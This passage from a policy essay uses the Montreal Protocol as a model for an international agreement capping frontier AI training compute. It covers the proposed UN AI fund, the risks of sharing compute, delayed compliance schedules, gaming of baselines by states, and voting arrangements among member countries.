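| Scher and colleagues | Security and AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Yes, these are inducements to join |
| *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* | Access to a jointly trained model | Yes, they must take part in the project |
| Dennis and colleagues | Resources, access or money | Optional, depending on the motive |
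| Adan and colleagues | Economic gains, technology and skills | Safety conditions, with no treaty named |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Benefits of safe AI | No |
| United Nations | Money for skills, compute, data and models | No |

Conditional access has a practical weakness because most countries already have access. In January 2025 OpenAI's ChatGPT was unavailable in only seven UN member states and parts of Ukraine, according to Dennis and colleagues. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of the same report by Clare, Manning and Dennis, adds that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. To use existing models as an inducement, members would have to cut off countries that can use them today, which is closer to a trade ban than to a payment. They could not take back copies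 that people had already downloaded.

### The UN's proposed fund

The UN plan sorts countries into five tiers. Tier 0 countries have unreliable electricity and internet connections, few experts and usually no national strategy for AI. Tier 1 countries have some computing equipment in universities or government institutions and have begun trials of AI in areas such as health and farming. Tier 4 countries train their own large models. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion would help a group of tier 0 countries reach tier 1 within two to four years.

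Contributions would be voluntary and come mainly from governments and philanthropists. The UN also suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one.

The fund could release money as countries reached agreed milestones, as the Multilateral Fund came to do. The milestones would measure a country's gains in AI capacity, whereas China and India had to show cuts in CFC production. Recipients would sit on the steering committee with donors and UN agencies, but they would not have the guarantee that developing countries won in London of half the seats.

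In New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a global AI fund to support developing countries, and said this was less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). In a speech that the Daily Tribune (2026) printed, he said that the General Assembly had encouraged the idea. That July, the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, was still asking governments to establish the "proposed" fund (*SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026*, 2026).

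The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the same month. Its co-chairs found growing agreement on the need for "sustained investment", but the four areas of agreement in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* do not include a fund. In September, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) still described the fund as something that Guterres "has called for". *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that he is stepping down after ten years in office, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep calling for the fund.

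Private donors have moved faster. The Gates Foundation has pledged $1 billion over two years for AI projects, with about $400 million each for health and education and the rest for farming and for data in neglected languages, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*. A country's clinics and schools can benefit without its government accepting limits on AI. This is good for the recipients, but help that countries can get without joining an agreement reduces what they gain by joining one.

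### When sharing spreads the capability

A factory that had switched to cyclopentane and destroyed its old equipment no longer used CFC-11, and nothing its staff had learned would help anyone make the gas. AI chips are different because the same chip can run a crop-advice service or train a new model.

The proposed UN fund shows how little money a country would need to buy the chips for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The UN counts 92 member states as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small island countries. Splitting $3 billion equally among them would give each about $33 million, enough for roughly 1,000 H100s at the 2025 price if the country spent nothing on buildings, electricity or staff. At 40 per cent of full speed, those chips could complete the run in about four weeks. The danger is not immediate, because the country would also need data and skilled engineers,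 but the fund would pay for those too.

Renting would be cheaper still. The same run would take about 694,000 hours on a single H100, which would cost $1.4 million at an illustrative $2 an hour. A fund that gave countries computing time would therefore have to know how they used it. On-chip controls could help, but they still need development.

Spreading compute also makes an agreement harder to manage. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses giving poorer countries more compute to reduce inequality, but warns that states may find it harder to coordinate on responsible use once many of them have a lot of compute.

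API access carries less risk, because the model's weights stay with the provider, who can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. Recipients may dislike that control. It would revive India's 1990 worry about depending on foreign suppliers, since a company can stop the service overnight. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that had planned around shared benefits could be worse off after losing them than if it had never had them. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) think sharing is on course to reinforce the power of the United States and China.

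*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) considers an international body that would develop advanced AI and share it. It is unclear whether such a body could work, because its technology would have to be powerful enough to matter without spreading dangerous systems. The paper also questions whether access to AI would help poor communities more than other kinds of aid, given the obstacles to using it. Single-purpose tools, such as those for detecting disease outbreaks or defending computer networks, are safer to share, but they would interest a health ministry more than a government that wants its own AI industry.

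### Why ten extra years would be dangerous

CFCs damaged the ozone layer by accumulating, and the countries allowed a ten-year delay added little to the total. With AI, the danger could come from one developer on one occasion, so a delay for a single capable country could defeat the agreement even if every other country complied.

The limit also becomes easier to evade over time. Scher and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. The table shows the effect for 16 H100s, the largest group their treaty would leave unmonitored, again running at 40 per cent of full speed.

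| Years after the agreement starts | Compute needed to match a 10²⁴ FLOP model from the first year | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 201 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 22 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.5 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 44 minutes |

The trend may not last ten years, and the treaty's restrictions on research would slow it. But a country with a ten-year delay could legally continue the restricted research, and anyone could use what it published.

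Developers would also have a reason to move to a country with a delayed schedule. As a member, the country could buy chips, and a company could train its models there and sell the results over the internet to customers at home. The Protocol discouraged the equivalent move by counting imported CFCs towards the importer's consumption, whereas a limit on training applies only where the training happens.

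A country with no large data centres would gain almost nothing from a ten-year delay in restrictions on training frontier models. The delay would appeal mainly to countries able to train such models in that time, and those countries should not be given one.

A low ceiling for everyone would be safer than a delayed schedule for latecomers. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, any country may train models up to 10²⁴ FLOP with approval, which leaves latecomers some room to develop. This invites an objection like the one India raised in 1990, because the leading countries would keep the larger models they had already trained. Shared access to those models would partly answer that objection.

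### Duties that could wait

Many governments could not carry out an AI agreement immediately. According to the UN, 59 per cent of its member states had no national AI strategy in 2024, and the figure was 84 per cent among the least developed countries. Rich governments need time as well. The European Union has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by 16 months (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

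An agreement could therefore delay paperwork and institution-building without delaying the limit itself:

| Duty | Countries with large data centres | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above the limit | At once | At once |
| Register of large groups of chips | 3 months | 1 year |
| National law with penalties | 1 year | 3 years |
| National inspectors | 1 year | 5 years, with international inspectors until then |

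The periods are only illustrative. A country should lose its extra time when it builds a large data centre. The Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per head is a better model for this than a fixed list of developing countries, which would let the country keep its extra time. The limit tied the delay to how much a country consumed.

There is some support for unequal duties in AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) takes the UN climate convention as one of its models, including its principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has duties but some have heavier ones. Scher and colleagues would instead delay the full ban for everyone, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. That avoids creating a haven for developers, but the leading companies could keep advancing until then.

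### Gaming a compute baseline

Some governments might prefer national limits based on past compute, as the Protocol based its limits on past consumption. Using future years as the baseline would be a bigger mistake for AI than it was for CFCs.

A country that wanted a higher CFC baseline had to consume more in each of the three baseline years, using up the gas each time. Chips last for years, so a single purchase could raise the whole baseline. If the baseline were a country's average compute in 2028–2030, a government could spend about $312 million on 10,000 extra H100s at the start of 2028 and have them counted in all three years. Its limit would rise by the full 10,000, and it would already own the chips to fill it. The rush to buy would also increase the capability that the agreement was supposed to limit.

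A past baseline would prevent this, but governments would have to agree on how much compute each country had in, say, 2025. A country could overstate its chips to raise its limit, or understate them to keep some free from inspection. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips.

A uniform limit on each training run, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, avoids the problem because no country's past affects its limit. The fund would still need a cut-off date, as in the ozone fund's rule against paying to convert equipment installed after July 1995. Otherwise investors could build data centres just to be paid to convert them. Since a developer can expand a large data centre in about four months, the date would have to fall before serious negotiations began.

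### Which countries would need persuading

China's position has changed most since 1990. Tanner and colleagues report that the UN's scientific panel on AI puts the United States at about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China at about 15 per cent, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. An agreement would need China in its founding core, and China would more plausibly pay into a fund than draw on one.

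China and the United States are competing to recruit other countries. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. By then, Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories. Neither group exists to limit AI, but other governments can compare what each offers with what they would get from an AI agreement.

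India comes closest to playing the role it had in the 1990 ozone negotiations. Its bargaining power then came from its people's future demand for refrigerators, and now it comes partly from their use of AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe India as the largest open market for the big technology companies and the second-largest market for OpenAI. They suggest that it could demand both access to frontier systems and the means to develop them at home. An agreement could grant access, but giving India the means to develop frontier systems would break the limit. India's threat to stay out is also weaker than it was in 1990, because it already had CFC factories then but would need foreign chips to build frontier AI. It has had more influence over the discussion, as host of the February 2026 AI summit, which Guterres called the first major one anchored in the Global South, according to The Tribune's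 *AI future can't be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026).

Money would do little to attract the Gulf states. Dennis and colleagues list the United Arab Emirates with France and Canada as places where companies were already pursuing frontier capabilities in early 2025. The Emirates also want to be a supplier. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) describes discussions about using the Emirates' computing capacity and capital to support AI development in poorer countries, including in Africa. As with the Montreal Protocol, secure supplies, in this case of chips, would probably matter more to the Gulf states than a grant.

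Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are suppliers, and members could not enforce a chip ban without them. Their companies would lose sales, but a fund could at least estimate those losses. Taiwan endorsed Pax Silica's principles in a separate joint statement, and an AI agreement could do the same if China objected to Taiwan's membership.

Aid is the obvious way to persuade the poorest countries to join. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN received before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The poorest countries pose little danger today, but if they joined, developers would have fewer countries outside the agreement to move to.

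### A share of the votes

Developing countries also won a veto as a bloc in London, and an AI agreement could offer something similar. Suppose the agreement has 60 members, and six of them have frontier developers or essential chip suppliers. A decision needs two-thirds of all members, a majority of the six and a majority of the other 54. If everyone votes, any 27 of the 54 can block a proposal. The United States and China can't block one by themselves, because they need a third member of the six to prevent a majority in that group.

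That would give countries that fear a deal between the United States and China a real incentive to join, but it would be hard to persuade either government to accept it. Scher and colleagues expect their council to add other states with significant power or influence over AI development, but they argue that the agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve a change.

A serious objection to shared voting is that it is slow. Ozone negotiators had time to wait for the next annual meeting. But if the compute needed for a dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year, a limit that takes a year to renegotiate will be three times too high when it takes effect. The 27 countries could also delay an urgent change until donors increased the fund.

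The UN's Global Dialogue gives every government an equal seat, according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. But it is a forum for discussion, so the leading states risk little by attending. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including every government makes the forum legitimate but also makes substantial agreement harder. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027, when its current mandate ends.

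One compromise would be to give donors and recipients equal votes on the money, as they have in the Multilateral Fund, and let a small council change the technical limits. The council's changes could take effect at once but lapse after a year unless the full membership approved them. Countries outside the council would then have a say without being able to delay an emergency measure, though they could still let a necessary limit expire.

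Recipients would have the most reason to want a vote on suspending benefits. Even if they had one, an American company could still switch off its API, or its government could order it to. The Protocol pauses non-compliance proceedings when promised help doesn't arrive, but an AI agreement could adopt only part of that remedy. If help had not arrived, it could safely excuse a late report or a missing inspector, but not a banned training run.
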